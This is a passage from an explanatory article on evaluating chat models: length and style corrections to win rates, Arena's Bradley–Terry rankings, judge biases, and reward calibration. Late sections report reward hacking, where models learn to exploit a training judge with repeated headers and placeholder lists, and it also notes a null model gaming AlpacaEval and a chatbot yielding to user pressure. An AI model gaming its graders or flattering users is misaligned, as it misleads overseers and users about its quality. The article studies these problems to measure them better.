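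One of their side experiments gives more reason for caution. They trained Llama with and without GPT-4o's own answers among the candidates. The two models had nearly the same raw win rate, 41.8% and 40.9%, but their corrected scores were 43.9% and 37.0%. The model with the higher corrected score wrote answers twice as long (5,324 characters against 2,648). The correction therefore raised the verbose model's score and lowered the other's, the reverse of what most readers would expect.

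A plausible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that some of the longest answers were also the worst, perhaps because they rambled until they reached the token limit. The regression would then associate length with worse answers, and correcting for length would raise the score. This would be the truncation problem again, except with failures that are too long instead of short. Whatever the cause, the apparent benefit of about seven points from including GPT-4o's answers appears almost entirely in the corrected score.

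The corrected score can also look more precise than it is. In Tsai and colleagues' results, AlpacaEval reported standard errors of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates but at most 0.26 for corrected ones. They explain that the smaller figure describes only how well the regression fits and leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited set of instructions, so it should not be used to compare models. A launch post that printed "45.3% ± 0.3" would mislead readers about the score's precision, even if it quoted the software's output correctly.

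Adjusting for length does not correct a judge's other weaknesses. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues in which a "null model", which gives the same specially crafted answer to every instruction, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A high corrected score is therefore not proof of quality, though the result does not show that ordinary models exploit the benchmark in this way.

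### Correcting both the reward and the score

Evaluators apply the AlpacaEval correction after a model has finished training, so it changes the reported number and leaves the model's behaviour alone. Developers can also correct the reward during training, which does change behaviour. The method that Huang and colleagues propose, post-hoc reward calibration, works as follows:

1. Score a large collection of answers with an existing reward model.
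2. For each answer, estimate the average reward of answers of about the same length, by fitting a line through nearby points and giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Subtract this average from the answer's reward.

After calibration, an answer earns credit only for being better than usual for its length. Suppose answers of 2,000 characters earn an average reward of 3, and answers of 1,000 characters an average of 2. A long answer with a reward of 3.2 would previously have beaten a short one with 2.5, but it now loses because its calibrated reward is 0.2 and the short answer's is 0.5. The procedure needs no new data and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers.

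Huang and colleagues then used the calibrated rewards to train two models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they took five answers and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair without using a reward model during training. They tried each model with two reward models, and the table shows one combination per trained model.

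| Model | Training | Corrected win rate | Average length (characters) | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | ordinary reward | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | calibrated reward | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ordinary reward | 63.2% | 2,106 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | calibrated reward | 70.5% | 1,780 | 58.3 |

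The paper reports answer lengths but no raw win rates for the trained models. The lengths rule out hidden growth for Llama, whose answers became slightly shorter after training. Gemma's answers grew by 17%, much less than with the ordinary reward.

The missing raw scores matter because training and evaluation share an assumption. Calibration assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length, and length control removes the part of the judge's preference that correlates with length. If longer answers were better for some tasks, training would teach the model to give up that benefit, and the evaluation would not show the loss. Raw win rates, unlike the corrected scores, would show whether the judge prefers the calibrated model's actual answers to those of its uncalibrated counterpart.

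Huang and colleagues also varied the share of the estimated bias that they subtracted. For the Llama model in the table, increasing that share from none to all raised the corrected win rate in steps from 41.8% to 51.4%, while answers shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867. One would expect this steady rise if calibration improved quality, but might also expect it if training and evaluation had simply come to treat length the same way.

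The circularity is only partial. The reward models used in training were different from the GPT-4 judge used in evaluation, and the eight benchmarks, which cover subjects such as maths, general knowledge and following instructions, do not depend on preferences about length. Benchmark scores fell less for the calibrated models than for the uncalibrated ones, which is evidence for the method. The calibrated models still scored lower than the untrained models, so a headline of "win rate more than doubled" for Llama would omit a small decline on the benchmarks.

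Another of their checks, on RewardBench, is weaker than it looks. RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, and calibration improved the scores of 33 models by up to 3.1 points on average. But Huang and colleagues point out that always choosing the shorter answer would score 60% on this test, and 90% on its hardest group of chat questions. The test will therefore favour almost any method that reduces a reward model's bias toward long answers.

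Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, show how to report on length-aware training with less circularity. They study a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt, then reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. Building length into the score can cause a good long answer to be discouraged, because a bonus for short answers raises the average. When they applied one such method to stored groups of answers, nearly 12% of the answers switched between being reinforced and being discouraged.

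Weng and colleagues instead score quality first, then give a bonus only to shorter answers that are already above average. With Qwen3-4B, training on quality alone produced an average score of 32.0 over three benchmarks and an average output of 4,207 tokens. Adding the bonus gave a score of 32.3 and 2,845 tokens. Both figures are averages over three training runs. The paper reports the reduction in length in its own column beside every score, so readers can see that the outputs are a third shorter and decide how much that matters. It also gives results for several strengths of the bonus, much like ODIN's plot of score against length.

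### When longer answers are better

Many people object to length corrections because longer answers often contain more information. Explaining how mortgages work may take 400 words, while naming the capital of Peru takes one. The AlpacaEval regression, however, fits a single φ for each model, so it assumes that extra length affects the judge in the same way for every question.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, which compared corrected scores with the choices of human raters. It tested GPT-4's concise and detailed answers, described earlier, and a "quality enhanced" style, whose prompt asked for relevance and logic as well as rich detail. The table lists the judge's scores beside the human ratings.

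| Style | Humans, standard references | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The paper compares the length-controlled scores with the first column of human ratings, finds gaps of 7 to 24 points, and concludes that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. That comparison is not a fair test, because the correction isn't meant to predict how people will rate answers of different lengths. Comparing the scores with the last column is a better test, and it gives smaller gaps of about 6, 2 and 10 points.

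The ten-point gap is still a problem. At similar lengths, human raters preferred the quality-enhanced answers 58.9% of the time, but the length-controlled score was 49.4%, which implies no improvement over GPT-4's ordinary answers. Here the correction seems to have removed a real gain in quality along with the effect of length. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote new reference answers to a specified word count, and because those references match the tested model's length instead of adjusting it to the baseline's.

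Comparing answers of similar length is still a useful second method, because a judge reads real pairs of answers and the result doesn't depend on a regression estimate. The paper provides reference answers in five 200-word bands, up to 1,000 words. On these, GPT-4's verdicts were within about one point of the human ones for all three styles. The method takes more work, because someone must write and store good references at every length, and it may fail for answers of 7,500 characters.

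The same paper used both methods on TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. DPO made answers 39% to 45% longer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the win rate rose by 4.7 points against the standard references and by 3.2 points against references of similar length. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Length inflated the improvement in both cases, but most of it remained when the references were of similar length. This is a more favourable result than Singhal and colleagues found with much earlier models.

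Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that a reward model's preference for length can be legitimate. They divided human preferences from WebGPT into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" cases. An ordinary reward model disagreed with the human choice in 19% of the length-sensitive cases and 64% of the length-neutral ones. For a version using the ODIN method, which separates length from quality, the rates were 45% and 39%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 58%.

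These error rates make the damage look worse than it is. Bu and colleagues sorted the cases by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by an independent reading of the question. Any method that reduces how much a reward model favors length will almost inevitably lose accuracy in one group and gain it in the other. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of damage because it doesn't depend on the sorting, but the human choices that define accuracy may also contain some length bias.

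Bu and colleagues' own method learns from each prompt how much weight to give to length. Its overall accuracy was 63%, slightly above the ordinary reward model's. Their chatbot's answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning. After it, they averaged 261 with the ordinary reward model, 206 with ODIN and 228 with the new method. GPT-4o preferred the new method's answers to the ordinary model's in 37% of comparisons, preferred the ordinary model's in 28%, and rated the rest as ties. This suggests that some, though not all, of the usual growth in length is worth keeping. The experiments used small models and few datasets, and Bu and colleagues note that the tendency to exploit length does not appear in every combination of model and data.

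The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the corrected score as the true one, but it doesn't justify leaving out the length.

### How papers use the metric in 2026

Length-controlled win rates remain common in academic work on preference training. At least eight papers from June to November 2026 report them, including one by Tsai and colleagues. These papers are not a systematic sample, and they don't show how often companies use the metric in launch posts. They do show that researchers still use the metric after the models it was built around have fallen out of use.

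Researchers often choose the length-corrected win rate as their main result for a sensible reason. *LSC-DPO* (2026) makes it the primary metric because preference training can lengthen answers, and also reports the raw win rate. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also treats it as primary, citing automatic judges' preference for long answers. Its main results table gives the raw score, the corrected score and length, but its opening chart shows only the corrected score, so a slide that reproduces the chart alone will omit the raw score and length.

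Papers differ in what they report alongside the corrected score. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) gives the raw score, the corrected score and the average answer length, and notes that the model with the longest answers, averaging 312 tokens, also has the largest gap between raw and corrected scores, at 4.6 points. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports the corrected win rate with two uncorrected ones, one averaging the judge's probabilities and the other counting wins. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives raw and corrected scores in a table without a length column. The correction raises its Mistral model's score from 18.2% to 22.1% and lowers its Llama model's from 31.8% to 29.4%. This suggests that the two models write at different lengths relative to the baseline, but the table doesn't show by how much.

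Which method appears to win can depend on whether scores are corrected for length. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares ten training methods in a table. Its own method beats standard DPO on the corrected score, 49.0% to 48.2%, but loses on the raw score, 44.8% to 47.5%. The method's answers are about 9% shorter than standard DPO's, so either ranking is defensible. The table includes both scores and the answer lengths, so readers can judge for themselves.

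The metric is also used beyond chatbots. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the same kind of regression to translations and finds that corrected and raw scores agree to within one or two points, which is unsurprising because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. The paper estimates that the correction needs about 400 comparisons to be stable, and uses raw win rates for smaller groups.

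Some researchers use AlpacaEval's instructions without its length correction. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each trained model with its own starting model, which is the right baseline for measuring drift, and reports a raw win rate. It tells the judge not to prefer an answer just because it is longer. This may help, but it doesn't measure how much length still influences the judge. Checking that would require the answer lengths for both models.

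## Corrections for formatting and tone

In the drift table, the share of answers with headings or bullet points rises from 22% to 71%. A length correction removes the effect of this change only to the extent that formatted answers are also longer. Style control, which Arena applies to its public votes, corrects for formatting as well as length. Arena doesn't compare models against a fixed baseline, so style control adjusts a different kind of score.

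### How votes become strengths

In each Arena battle, a user compares answers from two anonymous models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Models face different opponents, so their raw win rates aren't comparable. A model that has mostly faced weak opponents will look better than it is.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, solves this by giving each model a strength β and assuming that

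P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B, and B wins 60% of its battles with C. Each result implies a difference in strength of about 0.41. The differences add up to 0.81, so the model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

Leaderboards convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists Gemini 4 Argon first with a score of 1517 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1509 on 22 October 2026. This 8-point gap implies that Gemini would win only about 51% of their battles.

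### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran the site. For each battle, it counts four features of both answers: length in tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. It expresses each difference as a proportion,

z = (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

and normalises the results so that the effects of different features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes 40 tokens against 20 a large difference (z = 0.33) and 520 against 500 a tiny one (0.02). The four differences then enter the same regression as the strengths:

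P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each γ measures how much voters reward one feature, and the new β values are the models' style-controlled strengths. All models share the same four γ values, whereas AlpacaEval's regression fits a separate length effect for each model.

These were the coefficients in August 2024. They describe the voters and models of that time, and nobody should apply them to current ones.

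| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as it usually does, then a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point lead on the leaderboard. If its answer instead has one standard deviation more lists, it wins less than 51% of the time.

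LMSYS concluded that length dominated and formatting was secondary. But in the second row of the table, where the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large. This is presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer, so when the regression includes only one of the two features, its coefficient includes part of the other's effect. The share of voters' preference attributed to formatting therefore depends on what else the regression includes.

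The corrections changed some ranks substantially. Five of these six models start in sixth place because models with statistically tied scores could share a rank.

| Model (August 2024) | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
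| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell twelve places, and Claude 3 Opus rose six. A buyer's opinion of either model would have depended heavily on which of the two rankings they had read. The announcement's summary is also slightly imprecise. It lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but the model stayed sixth on the overall ranking with both controls, although it rose from fourth to third on the harder prompts.

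### Emojis and sentiment

By 2025, many chatbots had become more cheerful. In April of that year, Arena extended the regression to include the number of emojis and the tone of each model's replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each model's side of a conversation as very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative.

After controlling for formatting, emojis and sentiment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7, whose responses are plainer, rose. Positive sentiment still had a strong effect when the regression left out formatting, and neutral and negative tones counted against a response.

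Very positive replies won 78% of battles against negative ones and 64% against neutral ones. These are raw win rates for each pair of tones, so they could partly reflect which models tend to write cheerfully. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this comes from users who ask a chatbot to roast them, in which case a negative tone is part of the task.

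### The traits nobody counted

A regression can remove only the effects of features that someone measured. Any other feature that wins votes still contributes to a model's estimated strength, β, which readers then take as a measure of substance.

Suppose flattering the reader adds 0.4 to the quantity inside the logistic function, and one model flatters in half its answers while its rivals never do. That model's β will be about 0.2 too high, or 35 points on the leaderboard. LLM Reference's record of the 22 October 2026 ranking shows about 34 points between first place and twenty-third. If the flattering answers were also longer, the length term would absorb some of this advantage, but the rest would count as quality.

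Sentiment control doesn't correct for agreement with users' mistakes or for false confidence. Arena instructed its classifier to ignore the user's messages and judge only the tone of the replies. That makes sense for measuring cheerfulness, but agreement depends on what the user said. "Yes, that's correct" has the same tone whether the user has just proposed that 7 × 8 is 56 or 54. Likewise, an answer in a calm, factual voice gets a neutral label whether it is right or wrong.

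Someone could build features for these traits, and LMSYS pointed out that a model could extract style features automatically, but somebody has to suspect a bias first. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives an example from May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Arena noticed that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to, so it added a regression term for each bias. Neither bias was related to answer quality, and without the new terms both would have affected the models' estimated strengths.

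Scale AI, which runs a rival leaderboard, controls for length, formatting and loading time (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). It includes loading time because its users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to arrive. They may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. "Style-controlled" therefore means something different on each site, and a report that uses the phrase should list the features it controls for.

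None of these corrections would help much with the chatbot in the drift table, which gives up more and more correct answers under pressure. If voters like being agreed with, its raw and style-controlled scores will both rise. Evaluators still need to measure directly how often it gives way.

### Style that comes with quality

Like the AlpacaEval correction, style control can remove real quality along with style. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and notes that, for example, an answer to a reasoning question is likely to be both longer and better if it works through the steps. Arena gives the same warning about controlling for sentiment.

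Because every model has its own strength term, the regression estimates the effect of length mainly from whether a model wins more often in battles where its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's. But a model may write more on the questions it answers best. The length coefficient then partly measures knowledge, and the correction lowers every verbose model's score as though the whole coefficient measured style.

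Controlling for loading time carries the same risk. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 and its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before replying, share second place without controls. Controlling for loading time alone moves them to fourth and seventh, respectively. If thinking improves the answers, part of the thinking version's drop is an over-correction, because the thinking causes both the delay and the improvement. Scale AI found that thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, though most of its users' prompts were easy. It also acknowledges that unobserved factors might explain the preference for style features.

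A more reliable method is to change an answer's style without changing its content. LMSYS said it planned randomised trials for this reason. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with automatic judges. It removed a pattern, such as bold text, from answers that contained it and had each judge choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with a list 75.8% and with emojis 86.8%, where an unbiased judge would have been near 50%.

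These percentages aren't comparable with Arena's small formatting coefficients, and not only because the judges differ. When two answers are otherwise identical, a very slight preference can decide every comparison. In real battles the answers differ in many ways, so the same preference would rarely decide the outcome.

The same paper's evidence about people is weaker because it comes from ordinary votes, and stronger models may simply use more formatting. In about 50,000 Arena battles, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. For lists, the figures were 38.8% and 31.7%. GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval show a much larger gap for bold text, 42.8% against 16.8%, so replacing human voters with a model judge probably makes formatting matter more.

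### How a reward model learns to like lists

Zhang and colleagues also tested how easily a reward model learns to prefer formatting. They started with human-style preference data labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair in which an answer contained the formatting pattern under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on this mixture and measured how often it preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

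| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Few people checking a sample by hand would notice them. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples favouring lists can bias a reward model towards them, but it doesn't show how common such bias is in ordinary datasets, because Zhang and colleagues added the pairs deliberately.

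The paper then trained chatbots on these rewards, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that used little formatting. It compared ordinary DPO, which learns from one fixed batch of answers, with methods that keep generating and scoring new answers. The latter amplified the formatting more. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and later rounds added more. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, so a model that keeps trying new answers soon learns to add lists. In a separate experiment with a Llama model that used more formatting to begin with, even the reward model trained without any added pairs increased the use of bold text and lists.

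Training a separate output to absorb the effect of formatting removed most of the formatting bias from a reward model. It reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, and accuracy fell by no more than about one point in any of RewardBench's four categories. The test excluded pairs where only one answer had the formatting, so it could not detect a loss on questions where a list helps. Deleting every formatted pair worked badly, because it threw away 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

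### Is style part of quality?

People who trust the raw ranking argue that presentation is part of the product. Numbered steps make assembly instructions easier to follow, and a kind tone matters to someone who has had bad news. On this view, a correction replaces what users chose with what a statistician thinks they should have chosen. Arena itself wrote in July 2026 that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is essential in chat.

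One argument for scoring substance alone is that most people don't check the facts in an answer before they vote, so polish can win votes for a response that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues report cases where bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content. Another argument is that if headings raise a score with less effort than accuracy does, developers who compete for the score will add headings.

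Both arguments are right about some answers, but the regression can't separate those answers. A list that makes a recipe usable adds as much to the count as a list that breaks one simple sentence into three bullets. The coefficients also average over people who like formatting and people who find it tiresome, and over tasks where it helps and tasks where it gets in the way. The raw ranking therefore measures which model's replies these voters prefer, and the controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if style were equal. Calling either one the true ranking assumes that one side of the dispute is right.

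Publishing both rankings serves readers with different needs. A company choosing a chatbot for the public may reasonably start with the raw scores, while one that plans to impose its own format or pass the text to other software has more use for the controlled scores. Publishing the coefficients as well shows how strongly voters rewarded each feature, so readers can judge whether the correction is plausible. Scale AI also reports each model's rank under each control separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without controls, first with formatting controlled and fourth with length controlled, which shows that length accounts for its fall.

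Anyone can also check a correction by rerunning it. In December 2025, LMArena, as the company was then called, released *Arena-Rank*, the code behind its leaderboards, with an example that reproduces style control. The company has also released 140,000 battles to use with the code.

Correcting for style doesn't settle the worry about hidden errors, because style is only a rough proxy for them. Arena's newer factuality ranking looks for errors directly. It extracts individual claims from answers, checks them with search agents and blends the result with the votes. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how factual a model is and how much people like it. That supports measuring factuality separately, but doesn't show that style causes the difference between factuality and popularity.

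The check should catch some confident falsehoods that style control misses, but it won't catch most flattery because it covers only claims that someone could verify on the web. For example, if a chatbot tells a user that their dull business plan is brilliant, the check skips that statement because it is an opinion.

### What Arena shows in late 2026

The text leaderboard now opens on the style-controlled ranking. LLM Reference labels it the default view in its October 2026 records, and Arena's own changes suggest the same. In August 2025, Arena announced that its Search leaderboard, for models that look things up on the web, would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores because style had different effects there. Arena would not have needed to announce this if uncorrected scores were already the norm. No later entry up to late October 2026 reverses it.

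The raw text ranking is still public. When Arena released its historical scores in April 2026, it provided versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks.

The features in the default correction are harder to identify. Arena's documents clearly tie only the four style features from 2024 (length, headers, bold text and lists) to it. Arena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category, but its changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 never mentions sentiment control, and the April 2026 release has no sentiment-controlled version. Tone and emojis therefore most likely remain uncorrected. The terms for screen position and shared company, added in May 2026, deal with how Arena collects some of its votes, not with how models write. Factuality is a separate option in a filter called "Corrections", according to Arena's *How to see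 AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

The default ranking matters because people copy it. A developer who writes "first on Arena's text leaderboard" in a launch post is quoting a corrected score, probably without thinking of it as one, while "first in Search" in the next line would refer to a raw score. Neither statement is deceptive, but to make them usable, the developer needs to name the ranking and its date, give the model's position in the other version, and say how the length and formatting of the model's answers have changed since the start of training.

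## Choosing and calibrating the judge

The raw win rates in the drift table all come from one judge, and another judge could have scored the same answers quite differently. A judge is especially likely to score drift as improvement if it has the same stylistic biases as the model, belongs to the same model family, or supplied the reward during training. A developer can also accidentally hide drift by changing judges between two reports.

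### Judges with different tastes

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers designed to differ in one respect. In the style pairs, one answer used markdown formatting (such as headings, bold type and bullet points) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. In the length pairs, one answer was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other without adding any facts. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it picks the other.

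| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias, the tendency to pick whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04 for any judge. Many evaluators show each pair in both orders to cancel it, but this does not correct for style bias, because an answer keeps its formatting in either position.

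These judges are no longer current, so the spread between them matters more than any single figure. The chatbot's answers in the drift table became longer and more heavily formatted. Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reward both changes, GPT-4o's scores would barely change, and Claude Sonnet 4 would reward the formatting but slightly penalize any padding.

Human readers don't seem to share most of the judges' preference for markdown. On 30 of the style pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. Content also affects the judges' preference for length. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

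Better prompts do not reliably reduce a judge's style bias. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Another set-up had the judge reason, use a scoring rubric and compare the answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on the benchmark MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but also raised its style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who picked the set-up with the best human agreement would have ended up with a judge slightly more biased towards formatting.

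### Judges that favour their own family

It is hard to tell favouritism from merit. If GPT-4o gives its own answers high marks, they may simply be good. If its marks are higher than those of human raters, it may be lenient with everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these explanations with a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

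Leniency and β describe how the judge marks in general. The self-bias γ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answer over another model's answer of the same human-rated quality. The family bias λ is the extra credit it gives answers from other models in its family.

In one study, nine models answered 596 prompts, three people rated every answer on six qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the same nine models then acted as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

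Even small biases matter because good models score close together. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a self-bias of about 0.02 is comparable to the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The results held after controlling for answer length and when the human scores were replaced with those of unrelated models. They still depend on the assumption that people and judges prefer the same styles, so some of the "family" bias could be a preference for a style that the family's models share.

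If a judge adds 0.02 to every answer from its own model family, the bonus cancels out when a developer compares a model from that family with an earlier checkpoint, but it distorts a comparison with a competitor's model from another family. The bonus would no longer cancel out if training made the model's answers more like the judge's own, which could plausibly happen when the reward is based on the preferences of a model from the same family. *Play Favorites* did not test whether this happens.

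### Changing the judge between two reports

Dubois and colleagues scored five models on AlpacaEval with three different judges. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so it scores 50% with every judge. The table gives the win rates of the other four.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
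| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges put the models in the same order, and neither Claude 3 Opus nor Mistral Large ranked itself first, which is reassuring for readers who only want a ranking. But Mistral Large's score ranges from 28.2% to 45.5% depending on the judge. A report that switched its judge from GPT-4 Turbo to Mistral Large would show a 12.8-point gain for Mistral Large even though the model had not changed.

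Mistral Large as judge also raised the other three models' scores by 4 to 10 points, so self-bias does not explain all of its own gain. It seems to rate the baseline and the other models more similarly. Its own answers gained about six points more than the others did on average.

A developer who needs a new judge can avoid the problem by using it to regrade the old model's saved answers and reporting both results. The same applies to a new judge prompt, since Soumik's results show that changing the prompt alone can change verdicts substantially.

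### Grading the same answers with two judges

The most direct way to find out whether a model has learned to exploit its training judge is to have a second judge mark the same answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the test answers. Claude is a stronger model from another family, but it costs at least twenty times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so developers seldom train against such a judge.

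They track the reference score, the training reward and two measures of disagreement between the judges:

- Gap: the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score.
- Overclaim fraction: the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge marks as unmet.

Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the reference score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. At step 600, the reference judge scored the model lower than at step 240. In a second experiment, on science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

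The medical gap at step 600 came mainly from the training judge accepting criteria that the reference judge rejected. Among criteria with positive weights, the training judge accepted 87.7% and the reference judge 48.7%. The overclaim fraction, meaning criteria that only the training judge accepted, was 41.5%, or nearly half of everything it accepted. Only 2.5% of criteria were accepted by the reference judge but rejected by the training judge. These figures differ from the overall scores because they cover only criteria with positive weights.

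Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this divergence, because it would only shift a score by a constant. But a judge with fixed error rates can still widen the gap between its score and the true share of met criteria. If a judge always accepts 95% of met criteria and 50% of unmet ones, and the share of met criteria falls from 60% to 40%, its score falls from 77% to 68% and the gap widens from 17 points to 28. Such a judge's scores cannot rise while the true share falls, so the opposite directions of the two curves are better evidence than the size of the gap.

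These results show that a judge's error rates changed, but not which judge's. The reference judge could have scored the new answers too low, but *Rubric Dropout* reports that answers late in training were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which suggests that the training judge was at fault. In the science run, every late answer also hit the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the fall there.

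The paper's remedy leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't exploit any single criterion every time. With about half the criteria left out, the average reference score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. On the medical questions, the training reward was 98.0% without the remedy and 97.6% with it, so anyone choosing between the two runs by training reward would have chosen the one with the lower reference score. Nearly all these results come from single runs, so the two-point medical difference in particular may be noise.

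### How far a stronger judge helps

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares weak and strong training judges, using a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. At every checkpoint, it takes the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and computes the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject. Counting only these criteria isolates what the model has just learned to get credit for.

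| Training judge | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, medicine | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

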